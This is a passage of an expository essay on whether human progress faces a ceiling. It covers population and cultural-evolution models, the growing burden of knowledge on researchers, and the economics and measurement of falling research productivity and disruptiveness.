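Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that bone tools were part of a larger set of skills. Henrich had earlier suggested that people used some of the tools to make warm clothing, and losing that would have been more serious. But they left a full defence of the Tasmanian case for another paper and maintained that little in the theory depends on it. The small size of the toolkit is better established than the losses. It fits the idea that isolation holds a population back, though a single island cannot show that isolation was the cause.

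### Five separated regions

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) used the same rise in sea level to compare whole continents. In his model, each person is equally likely to invent something, everyone in a region can use what is invented there, and better technology allows the region to feed more people. A region with more land starts with more people, so it produces more inventions and pulls further ahead.

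The flooding of land bridges nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. In 1500, these five places ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. Flinders Island came last, as its people had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to area, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

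Kremer also chose the rate of invention that gave the correct population density for the Old World, then used it to calculate how densely populated each region should have been.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
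| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions are good for Australia and Tasmania but more than six times too low for the Americas. The odds of 1 in 120 also overstate the evidence, because the regions differed in more than area. A large landmass is more likely to have plants and animals worth domesticating, for example, which would help its people regardless of how many inventors they had. Five regions are too few to separate these explanations.

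Kremer's main model has no plateau because nobody in it forgets anything. He said in a footnote that adding forgetting could give a region several possible steady levels of technology, as well as paths to extinction, but he thought this mattered little for the world as a whole.

### Counting tools

Researchers have more cases to compare when they study smaller societies. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing gear that ten island societies in Oceania had used. Larger populations had more kinds and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of gear. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar relationship among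 40 groups of farmers and herders.

Collard nevertheless joined Vaesen in the 2016 critique, which counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only the two studies above supported an effect of population. In four of the other six, toolkits varied only with measures of environmental risk.

Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies measured the wrong population. Most of them used a census of each local group, even where neighbouring groups traded, intermarried and shared inventions. One sample treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although they intermarried and held rituals together every year. The census figures were also poor. Henrich and colleagues checked 15 groups against a source that had accepted only hard numbers, and just one figure matched. For one group, one source gave 360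 people and the other gave 3,900.

Errors of this size could easily hide a real effect, so the six negative results do not refute the theory, though they don't support it either. However, if researchers cannot measure who learns from whom, defenders of the theory can blame any negative result on unrecorded contact.

Vaesen and colleagues also question the two positive studies because neither accounted for specialisation. Larger societies have more full-time smiths and carpenters, who can master difficult techniques through practice, without lucky copies. Henrich and colleagues answer that specialisation is itself part of cultural evolution, a way for a society to hold more knowledge than one person can learn. Which mechanism is at work matters little for the question of a ceiling, because in both cases a larger population knows more without its members having better minds.

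### Whether people copy the best

The critique's main theoretical objection is that people rarely learn in the way Henrich's model requires. Many field studies have found that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Vaesen (2012) examined other learning rules in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*. If learners copy the most common behaviour, skill no longer depends on population size, and if they copy people at random, skill depends on population size only within a certain range.

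Henrich and colleagues reply that children learn the basics from their parents and later learn from anyone who is clearly better. The Aka of central Africa, for instance, say that they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. Henrich had already considered such a mixture in 2004 and found that learning from parents slows the change in skill but leaves the required population the same, as long as people sometimes copy the best. His equation assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they lose some, the society needs more people, up to about twice as many when half of the learners copy the best.

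A second theoretical dispute is over what complexity means. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) instead defined complexity by how much the parts of a technology depend on one another, and population size then mattered much less in their simulation. Henrich and colleagues point out that the effect of population size returned in the same simulation when learners copied the best.

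### Experiments

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unrecorded contact, because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a complex fishing net, which earned more. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead. Large groups also improved their tools more often.

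The players could see how well others had done and copy anyone they liked. According to Henrich and colleagues, people in such experiments tend to copy successful players, though not always the best ones, and group size still matters. Most other experiments of this kind have had similar results. One found no effect of group size, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of its task. All of these experiments involve small groups over a short time, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how strong it was in prehistory.

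Too much contact can hinder cultural accumulation. In a 2016 experiment, Derex and Boyd found that partly connected groups produced more complex solutions than fully connected ones. When everyone could see everyone else's work from the start, they tended to settle on the same approach. Separate subgroups explored different approaches and had more to combine later.

In 2019 Derex and colleagues tested whether people have to understand a technology to improve it. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five tries, and the next person in the chain saw the settings and speeds of the last two tries. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the participants became no better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

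In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not speed up progress. Most theories covered only one of the two relevant physical principles, and people who received a theory tended to explore fewer settings.

A society can therefore improve some technologies beyond its members' understanding. This works best when people can easily try a change and see at once whether it helped. It works less well in subjects such as pure mathematics, where people pass on explanations that the next generation has to understand to build on them.

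### A ceiling that moves

In 2016 Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich described a society as a *collective brain*, in which new ideas arise as many people exchange and recombine what they know, often without anyone intending the result. They argued that a society's rate of innovation depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they learn from one another and how much variety they bring. These correspond roughly to *N*, α and β in Henrich's model. A society can improve all three without any change in its members' natural ability.

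In these models, the level at which a culture plateaus depends on the population and its connections, so it can change while the minds stay the same. This happened to the Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. The group went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught the skills again.

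If a whole civilisation stopped progressing, its members could also mistake a limit set by their numbers or their ways of sharing knowledge for a limit of their minds. They could test this by increasing their numbers or improving how they share knowledge, and seeing whether progress resumed.

Even if more people can raise the ceiling, it can still hold in practice, because finite resources limit population growth. If the ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the population size *N*, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the population again. Population growth may also stop helping. In the model in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* (André and Baumard, 2020), knowledge can become so extensive that people have no time left to add to it after learning what is already known, so more people in the same position contribute nothing new.

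## When there is too much to learn in one life

André and Baumard illustrate their model with a story by the Italian writer Dino Buzzati. Gustave Eiffel persuades his workers to keep building his tower past the planned 300 metres. They climb to the top every morning and back down every evening. Eventually the climb takes up the whole working day, and the tower stops growing.

Knowledge might stop growing for the same reason:

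1. People have to learn what others already know before they can add to it.
2. The more there is to know, the longer this takes.
3. Lives are finite.
4. At some point, therefore, a whole life is only just long enough to learn what others already know.

This is the clearest argument that progress has a hard ceiling if human minds do not improve, because it does not assume that any question is too difficult for them. Even if every remaining discovery were easy for someone at the frontier of knowledge, nobody would live long enough to reach that frontier.

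### A career that runs out of time

Suppose everyone starts learning at 5 and retires at 65. People learn 10 units of knowledge a year and have to learn everything already known before they can do research. Each year that a generation spends on research adds 2.5 units. The first generation inherits 200 units, so its members reach the frontier at 25 and add 100 units in the 40 years they have left.

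| Generation | Units to learn | Age at the frontier | Years left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 25 | 40 |
| 2 | 300 | 35 | 30 |
| 3 | 375 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 473 | 52 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 570 | 62 | 3 |
| 14 | 590 | 64 | 0.95 |

Research time shrinks by a quarter in each generation, and knowledge approaches 600 units, the most anyone can learn in 60 years. If every project takes at least a year, the 14th generation discovers nothing.

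If research became twice as productive, the society would add 5 units a year instead of 2.5 and approach the same ceiling of 600 units sooner. The ceiling would rise only if people worked for longer, learned faster or needed to learn less.

### Mesoudi's two models

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, turned the argument into two models. The first is Henrich's population model with a copying loss that grows in proportion to *z*, the complexity that the culture has already reached. The loss now covers the cost of learning as well as the mistakes:

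change in *z* = −α × *z* + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

As before, β is the spread among learners' copies and *N* is the number of learners. Complexity levels off at

*z*max = (β ÷ α) × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Each generation, the culture closes a fraction α of the remaining distance to this ceiling. With Mesoudi's illustrative values (100 people, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05), the ceiling is about 1.3 units, and a culture that starts from zero gets 89% of the way there in ten generations.

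The second model follows individual people and discoveries. Knowledge is a ladder, and people must learn its steps in order. Each step has 100 possible ideas, of which about half are useless and a few are very good. Everyone has 1,000 units of effort to use in a lifetime. Copying a step takes 5 units, and trying out a new idea takes 10, whether or not it works. People copy everything they can and then use any remaining effort to invent.

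Invention stops when copying leaves too little effort for one more attempt. The highest step is therefore about

steps = (lifetime budget − cost of one attempt) ÷ cost of copying one step

Putting different values into this formula shows what raises the ceiling.

| Change to the model | Steps at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 198 |
| Trying out an idea costs half as much | 199 |
| Copying a step costs half as much | 396 |
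| People have twice the lifetime budget | 398 |
| Copying a step costs 1 instead of 5 | 990 |

Making invention easier makes almost no difference, because people near the ceiling spend nearly all their effort on copying. A larger population also doesn't add steps, but it improves them. More people try more of the 100 ideas for each step, so they are more likely to find the best one. If learners can pick the best available idea at every step, adding people stops helping at about 100. If they copy everything from the most successful person, it stops helping at about 1,000, because they copy that person's weaker ideas too.

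Mesoudi also tried a version in which accumulated culture reduces the effort needed to copy and to invent, as the printing press and new scientific instruments have done. Complexity then rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. It levels off only because Mesoudi does not let the effort needed for either activity fall below 1 unit. Mesoudi acknowledges that without this minimum, learning would become effortless and accumulation would never end.

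The argument therefore works only if every step takes some minimum time to learn. If each step takes at least an hour, enough steps will fill any finite life. But if each step took half as long as the one before, a person could learn any number of steps in less than twice the time needed for the first.

### Evidence that the burden is growing

Mathematics fits the argument's first premise well, because pupils learn it in roughly the order of its discovery. British children learn arithmetic, which the Babylonians had by about 2000 BC, at the age of 5 to 7. They learn algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus, which dates from the 1680s, at 16 to 18. Students learn measure theory, which dates from around 1900, at 22 or later. Mesoudi exaggerates when he adds that British master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. Many of them study stochastic calculus, which Kiyosi Itô developed in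 the 1940s.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) reasoned that inventors can respond to growing knowledge by studying for longer or by specialising, and that specialists then have to work in teams. He tested this against inventors' careers, using 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999 and birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors.

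| Measure | Trend | Fields of technology with this trend |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | up from 1.73 to 2.33 | 36 of 36 |
| Age at first patent | up by 0.66 years per decade | 29 of 36 |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | down by about 6% per decade | 34 of 36 |

Each trend could have another cause. Cheaper communication, for example, would also make teams larger. But the trends are harder to explain in other ways when taken together. If inventors were studying for longer and the frontier of knowledge were no further away than before, they should know more fields, but Jones found that they were moving between fields less.

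The age data are the weakest part of this evidence. Jones could find birth dates for only about 7.5% of US inventors, mostly people who had at some point filed a patent independently of a company. He counted only first patents after 1985 by people aged 25 to 35. The average age at first patent, about 29, also rose slowly. At 0.66 years per decade, it would take some 550 years to reach 65.

Jones found a similar pattern among Nobel prizewinners and great inventors. According to Mesoudi's summary, the age at which they were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Nobel prizewinners also received their doctorates about four years later. The decline in their output after 40 stayed the same, so the productive part of their careers became shorter. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) reports that they did not make up for the later start by producing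 more after early middle age.

A recent test supports only part of this account. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined 47,959 papers from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022 the average team grew by 37.3%, and each paper covered a slightly narrower range of topics, as Jones would expect. But individual scientists did not become narrower. The breadth of their earlier work rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to distinguish from no change. This result comes from about 1,300 established researchers over roughly a decade, so it can't rule out a slow narrowing over a century, but it suggests that much of the recent adjustment has come from larger teams.

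### Longer lives and better teaching

A longer working life raises the ceiling but can't remove it. If the people in the career example retired at 85 instead of 65, their ceiling would rise from 600 units to 800. Even people who lived for many thousands of years would have a ceiling of this kind, though a very high one.

Longer lives may not increase discoveries proportionally. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study of how creativity changes over a career. James Evans, a sociologist who worked on the study, calls the change "intellectual aging" and thinks it is partly social, because well-known scholars are pressed to return to the work that made them famous. If so, institutions could reduce it without changing anyone's brain. The size of the effect is also in dispute. The study measured both novelty and disruption,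 which is roughly how far a paper displaces the work it builds on, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the usual measure of disruption.

Better teaching has the same kind of effect as a longer life. If people learned twice as fast, the ceiling in the career example would double to 1,200 units. Teaching is already very efficient, since a British student covers nearly 4,000 years of mathematics in about 17 years. Jones expects physiological limits on how fast people can absorb knowledge. If human cognition stays fixed, society could approach those limits but not raise them.

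### Theories that replace many facts

People don't have to learn everything their predecessors knew. British schoolchildren don't learn to calculate in the Babylonian base-60 system. Newton's laws cover falling stones, tides and the orbits of planets, which would otherwise need separate rules. Jones suggests that a scientific revolution could reduce the burden of knowledge by simplifying a whole subject.

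This remedy could in principle remove the ceiling. If new theories kept replacing old knowledge quickly enough, people could still reach the frontier within a lifetime, however much the society discovered. The time needed for learning would then have no minimum of the kind that Mesoudi assumes.

But a short theory can take a long time to learn. The equations of general relativity fit on one line, but students need years of mathematics to use them. Mesoudi points out that people also seem to find evolution by natural selection harder to grasp than the mistaken theories it replaced. And some knowledge is hard to compress. Biologists have no general law that predicts what each of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes does.

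Quantum mechanics, the structure of DNA and plate tectonics each simplified a large subject during the 20th century, yet the age at which people made great achievements rose by about six years. Such simplification probably made the rise smaller, but it did not keep up with the growth of knowledge.

### Looking things up instead of learning them

Books and computers can hold knowledge that nobody has memorised, and people can often use a result without knowing how anyone reached it. A mathematician can apply a theorem without reading its proof. André and Baumard point out that most people benefit from the internal combustion engine while knowing almost nothing about how it works. In the wheel experiment by Derex and colleagues, participants even improved a device without understanding it.

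These cases weaken the argument's first premise. In Mesoudi's second model, people have to learn every earlier step before they can add another. If they could treat most of those steps as finished parts and learn only what each part does, they could add many more. They would still have to learn enough to know what to look for and understand what they find. The ceiling would disappear only if the amount they had to learn stopped growing.

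Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2025), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, added a search tool to Mesoudi's model. Their simulated society has 100 people in a social network, each with the usual budget of 1,000 units. Copying a step from a neighbour still takes 5 units, but an algorithm with access to every invention so far can supply the best available version of the next step for 1 unit. The algorithm only passes on what people have invented, so it counts as a tool under fixed cognition.

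The more often people used the algorithm, the more steps they climbed, but their knowledge was most useful when they combined the algorithm with learning from neighbours. In the best case, they had about one neighbour each and used the algorithm about 70% of the time. People in the model try to invent a step only when they can't copy one, so if the algorithm spreads the first workable idea to everyone, few people look for a better one, and the society climbs many steps that are mediocre.

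Complexity still levelled off in every case, because the budget was finite and even using the algorithm took up some of it. Search that uses little of the budget therefore moves the ceiling in this model but doesn't remove it. The algorithm is also unrealistically good, since it has access to the exact value of every invention.

Something similar may be happening in real science. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study by Evans and colleagues of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another. The study covers many kinds of AI, not only search tools, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also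 affect their output.

### Specialists and teams

Specialisation reduces what each person has to learn without reducing what the society knows. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

In Jones's model, the knowledge behind a technology forms a circle, and each inventor masters an arc of it. An inventor who covers a quarter of the circle needs three colleagues to cover the rest. As knowledge grows, inventors can choose narrower arcs and join larger teams. In the patent data, inventors of drugs worked in teams of 2.91 on average and inventors of amusement devices in teams of 1.41, but the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields. Inventors in more demanding fields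 had apparently specialised more instead of training for longer.

Whether specialisation could remove the ceiling depends on how much everyone still has to learn in common. Specialists need a shared language and enough of one another's subjects to work together. Suppose that this shared part is always 5% of all knowledge and that specialists divide the rest. In the career example, nobody can learn more than 600 units, and the shared part alone reaches 600 when the total is 12,000. Specialisation could therefore raise the ceiling at most twentyfold, however many specialists there were. If the shared part stopped growing while the rest continued to grow, this limit would disappear, although a finite population would still have only so many specialists. The gradual rise in the age at first patent suggests that specialisation has not absorbed the whole burden.

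Narrow experts may also have fewer good ideas. Jones assumes that broader knowledge makes inventors more creative, because they have more facts and methods to combine. His model leaves out the time and effort of forming and running teams, which could be considerable. A team of 4 has 6 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 40 has 780.

Researchers also have to keep up with one another's discoveries. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) calculates what this costs when every researcher follows the same frontier. A researcher who has fallen behind has to catch up before advancing it. Just after an advance only one person is at the frontier, so most of the community's effort goes into catching up. For *N* researchers, the frontier moves at a speed of

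√(2*N* ÷ π)

In the time each person takes to do one thing, 100 researchers advance the frontier by about 8 steps and 10,000 researchers by about 80, so a hundred times as many people make progress only ten times as fast.

This model has no ceiling, and a large enough community can move the frontier at any speed. André and Baumard reach a less hopeful result because in their model each new discovery takes time to learn. A larger population produces more discoveries, but its members also have to spend more time learning them. The speed of progress therefore approaches a maximum, however large the population grows. André and Baumard call this cultural interference.

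Scientists can reduce both burdens by dividing into smaller fields and following only their own. They may then miss discoveries that depend on combining distant fields, but there is little sign of this so far. Nee and colleagues found that although papers now cover a narrower range of topics, the work they cite is at least as varied as in 2010.

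## Falling research productivity: a slowdown or a ceiling

A researcher today might achieve less than one a century ago, partly because reaching the frontier takes longer and partly because people tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Economists have tried to measure the combined effect of all such causes by comparing the amount of research with the progress that results.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known comparison. (This Jones is Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, and not the Benjamin Jones who studied inventors' careers.) They defined research productivity by the equation

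productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If crop yields keep growing by 1.5% a year while the number of plant breeders doubles, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues usually estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

| Field | Output | Growth in research effort | Research productivity at the end, compared with the start |
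|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Density grew by a steady 35% a year | 18-fold | 1/18 |
| Four US crops, 1969–2009 | Yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year on average | 6-fold to 24-fold | About 1/6 to 1/24 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Yearly approvals showed little trend | 9-fold | 1/5 |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | Productivity growth slowed | 20-fold | Less than 1/20 |

Drug research had an even worse record before 2007, by which time its productivity had fallen to an eleventh of its 1970 level. These figures are based on the number of drugs approved, so a drug that millions of people take counts as much as one that hardly anyone needs. Bloom and colleagues therefore also compared falling death rates from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific papers on each, and again found that research productivity had fallen.

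Across the whole economy, research productivity fell by just over 5% a year, halving every 13 or 14 years. This estimate uses graduates' wages to work out the number of researchers, which may be unreliable if universities now admit less talented students than they used to. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other wage measures in the paper's *Online Appendix* (2019), and productivity still fell by 4.1 or 4.4% a year.

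These results don't show whether progress has a ceiling, because research productivity falls both in a slowdown and on the way to a hard ceiling. They also come from a period in which the number of researchers kept growing. Economists use an equation to work out what would happen if that growth stopped.

### The knowledge equation

The equation describes how fast knowledge grows:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *S*^λ × *A*^φ

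- *A* is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually measure it by productivity, which is what an economy can produce with given amounts of labour and equipment.
- d*A*/d*t* is the amount of knowledge that people add per year.
- *S* is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than twice as much, for example because two teams make the same discovery.
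- φ (phi) determines how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. If it is negative, they make later ones harder, because the easy ones have gone.
- θ (theta) is a constant that covers everything else, including how capable each researcher is.

If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers increases knowledge by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls as knowledge accumulates. The symbol β stands for 1 − φ, so a larger β means a faster fall.

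With a constant number of researchers and φ below 1, the equation has an exact solution:

*A*^β = *A*₀^β + β × θ × *S*^λ × *t*

where *A*₀ is the knowledge at the start. The right-hand side grows by the same amount every year, without limit, so *A* does too. Over long periods, knowledge grows roughly in proportion to *t*^(1/β). If β is 1, people add the same amount every year. If β is 3, knowledge grows as the cube root of time, which is a slowdown.

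A hard ceiling needs a different equation. Suppose the stock of possible ideas is finite, with a total of *K*, and researchers find a fixed fraction *r* of the remaining ideas each year:

d*A*/d*t* = *r* × (*K* − *A*)

Knowledge then approaches *K* and never passes it. The table compares three societies that each start with 1 unit of knowledge, which grows by 1% in the first year. The third has a finite stock of 5 units.

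| Knowledge reached | Years with exponential growth (φ = 1) | Years with a slowdown (β = 3) | Years with a hard ceiling (*K* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 69 | 233 | 115 |
| 4 units | 139 | 2,100 | 555 |
| 10 units | 230 | 33,300 | Never |
| 100 units | 461 | 33 million | Never |

The society with the ceiling stays ahead of the society with the slowdown for more than 4,000 years. The pace of progress, whether slow or fairly fast, is therefore poor evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

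Measuring β could in principle distinguish a slowdown from a ceiling. Bloom and colleagues estimated it by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which *A* grows. For chips that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. β stays constant in the kind of slowdown shown above, but in the society with a finite stock the same calculation gives *K* ÷ (*K* − *A*), which rises from 1.25 at the start to 5 when the society has 4 of its 5 units, and keeps rising. A β that climbed steadily for centuries would suggest a ceiling. But Bloom and colleagues have less than a century of data and calculated a single β for each field, so their results fit both curves.

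The estimates also differ greatly between fields. With the adjusted wages in the appendix, β is about 2.5 for the whole economy, 0.2 for chip density and as high as 6.4 for corn, while one measure for cotton is negative because research productivity rose. The equation may describe the past fairly well without holding for thousands of years. For example, if β stayed at 0.2 for chip density, a constant number of researchers would increase density with the fifth power of time forever, but transistors can't be smaller than atoms.

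### What a tenfold gain would cost

Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) gives two pairs of values that fit the economy-wide data. β is about 3 if extra researchers count in full (λ = 1), and about 2 if λ is 0.75.

With the first pair, if knowledge began at almost nothing, the cube of knowledge is proportional to all the research ever done. Doubling knowledge then takes 8 times the cumulative research, and a tenfold gain takes 1,000 times. If a society had needed 100 million researcher-years to reach its present level, it would need 100 billion in total for a tenfold gain. Ten million researchers would take about 10,000 years to do that work, and about 10 million years to achieve the next tenfold gain.

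With the second pair, a constant number of researchers needs about 100 times as long for a tenfold gain. This is much less than 1,000 times, but progress still becomes extremely slow. A society that wants results sooner can run its research faster or employ more researchers, and these have different effects in the equation.

Suppose first that everything involved in research happens 1,000 times faster, including the experiments. Each year outside then contains 1,000 years of research, so knowledge accumulates at 1,000 times the rate. Now suppose instead that the society has 1,000 times as many researchers working at normal speed. With λ at 0.75, they count for only

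1,000^0.75 ≈ 178

times as many, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The society would need 10,000 times as many researchers to match the speed-up. If everyone follows a single frontier, as in the model in which a hundred times as many researchers advance it ten times as fast, λ is 0.5, and the thousandfold increase counts for only about 32.

Neither change alters the shape of the curve. With β at 2, knowledge eventually grows as the square root of time, so after a long period the faster society would have about 32 times the knowledge it would otherwise have had, and the larger society about 13 times. With β at 3, the figures would be 10 and 5.6.

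People in the faster society learn no more in each subjective year than they would have in a year at normal speed, whereas in the larger society, progress within a single lifetime increases. The comparison assumes that every part of research can run faster, but some parts, such as waiting for a physical experiment, may not.

### Whether ideas are really harder to find

As the OECD notes, much of the dispute over Bloom and colleagues' results concerns how they measure research productivity. They treat it as constant only if the same number of researchers produces the same percentage gain each year. Suppose the same number of plant breeders adds two bushels per acre every year. That is a 2% gain when the yield is 100 bushels and a 1% gain when it is 200, so by this measure the breeders' productivity has halved, even though they still add two bushels a year.

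This objection is strong for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies density by about 3 million, while research effort rose only 18-fold, so each researcher added far more transistors per chip in 2014 than in 1971. The objection doesn't work for drugs, because Bloom and colleagues measured drugs by the number approved. It also doesn't work for the whole economy, because every economy-wide estimate of β is well above 1, and a β above 1 means that each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

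Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise Bloom and colleagues for generally dividing growth in a given period by research in the same period, because research can take decades to affect productivity. If research effort grows by 4% a year and takes 20 years to raise productivity, today's growth comes from fewer than half as many researchers as are working now, so the calculation understates their productivity. But a constant delay would lower every year's figure by about the same proportion, leaving the downward trend in place. Alston and Pardey also point out that knowledge can lose its value. Some crop research, for example, only prevents yields from falling as pests adapt, so it adds nothing to measured growth.

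A more serious challenge comes from measuring ideas separately from economic growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched US patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. In its data, as in Bloom and colleagues', research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. This ratio fell among publicly listed firms, which many earlier studies had relied on, but a growing share of patents came from other firms.

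Fort and colleagues also found that a 10% increase in a given firm's research spending went with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more by 2016. Firms that added patents faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth that patents did not account for fell, particularly after 2002.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of this work, attributes the slowdown to markets. Economy-wide productivity depends on how productive each firm is and how much of the market the most productive firms win. According to research it describes, the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share. Nobody knows why, though established firms may be keeping competitors out, or regulation may be making it harder for new firms to start.

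Markets plausibly explain part of the fall in research productivity for the economy as a whole and for crops, since a better seed doesn't raise yields until farmers buy it. They are a less plausible explanation for drugs, because regulators approve a drug before anyone can sell it, although stricter regulation could reduce approvals.

The patent results also conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Fort and colleagues count new patents, while Bloom and colleagues mostly measure percentage growth. For the stock of patents to grow exponentially with constant research, patents per dollar would have to rise as fast as the stock. Asterisk reports that the earlier version of the study put the rise in patents per dollar since 1977 at about 50%. US patent numbers passed 4 million in 1976 and 11 million in 2021, so the stock grew much more. Taken at face value,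 these figures suggest a φ between 0 and 1. Researchers would be finding more patentable ideas for the same money, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant.

Patents are an imperfect measure, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. The ideas that matter most for growth may be unpatented, and those could be getting harder to find. A firm's new ideas may also help other firms less than they used to, which would lower economy-wide growth without weakening the link between a firm's patents and its own growth.

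Bloom and colleagues had estimated that research productivity in private firms was falling by 8 to 10% a year. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) asked why firms had increased their research budgets if managers should have noticed such a decline and cut them. Using data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the return on an extra dollar in a firm's accumulated research had doubled since the 1970s.

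They attribute this to faster obsolescence. A firm needs a higher return on research if a competitor may soon make the results worthless. In 1979 VisiCalc introduced the spreadsheet for personal computers, and more than 18 rivals began developing their own features. In 1983 one of them, Lotus, released a design that soon replaced VisiCalc. Ando and colleagues inferred faster obsolescence rather than observing it directly. They relied partly on ruling out interest rates and the after-tax cost of research, which had both fallen, and partly on signs that firms had become stronger technological rivals.

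Their result shows that research is still profitable for the firms that do it, but not that it produces as much progress as before. A firm with a slightly better product can profit by taking customers from a rival, while society gains only the slight improvement.

Another explanation is that average research productivity falls as more people move into research from other jobs, as the economists Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in work cited by Fort and colleagues. If the people best suited to research enter first, later recruits lower the average, even if ideas are no harder to find. This effect ends when the share of researchers in the workforce stops rising.

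The reasons research productivity is falling matter to whether progress has a ceiling, although Lindsey (2023), in *Technological progress vs. diminishing returns*, argues that they don't matter to the outlook for growth as long as the fall continues. If the causes are bad markets, poor institutions or wasteful rivalry, a society could fix them without improving anyone's brain. If people are using up the easy discoveries, better organisation can only speed up the search. Better minds would face the same shortage, although they might find the hard discoveries sooner.

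### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined whether discoveries were becoming less disruptive, not just less frequent. They used citations to measure disruption in 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million US patents. They reasoned that later authors will cite only the new paper if it makes the work it built on obsolete, and will cite both if it only extends that work.

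A paper's disruption score is an average over all later papers that cite it or any work in its reference list. Each later paper scores +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both the paper and any of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

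Average disruptiveness scores fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010. The averages fell because the number of less disruptive works grew, while the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same.

Critics believe that much of the decline comes from flaws in the data. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest score, since nobody can cite its references. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues reported that many old papers have no references in the databases only because the records are incomplete. These false top scores became rarer as record-keeping improved, and they attributed the reported decline to this change. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found a similar problem with patents. The data left out citations to patents from before 1976, which made the earliest patents in the sample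 look more disruptive than they were. Correcting for this removed most of the decline.

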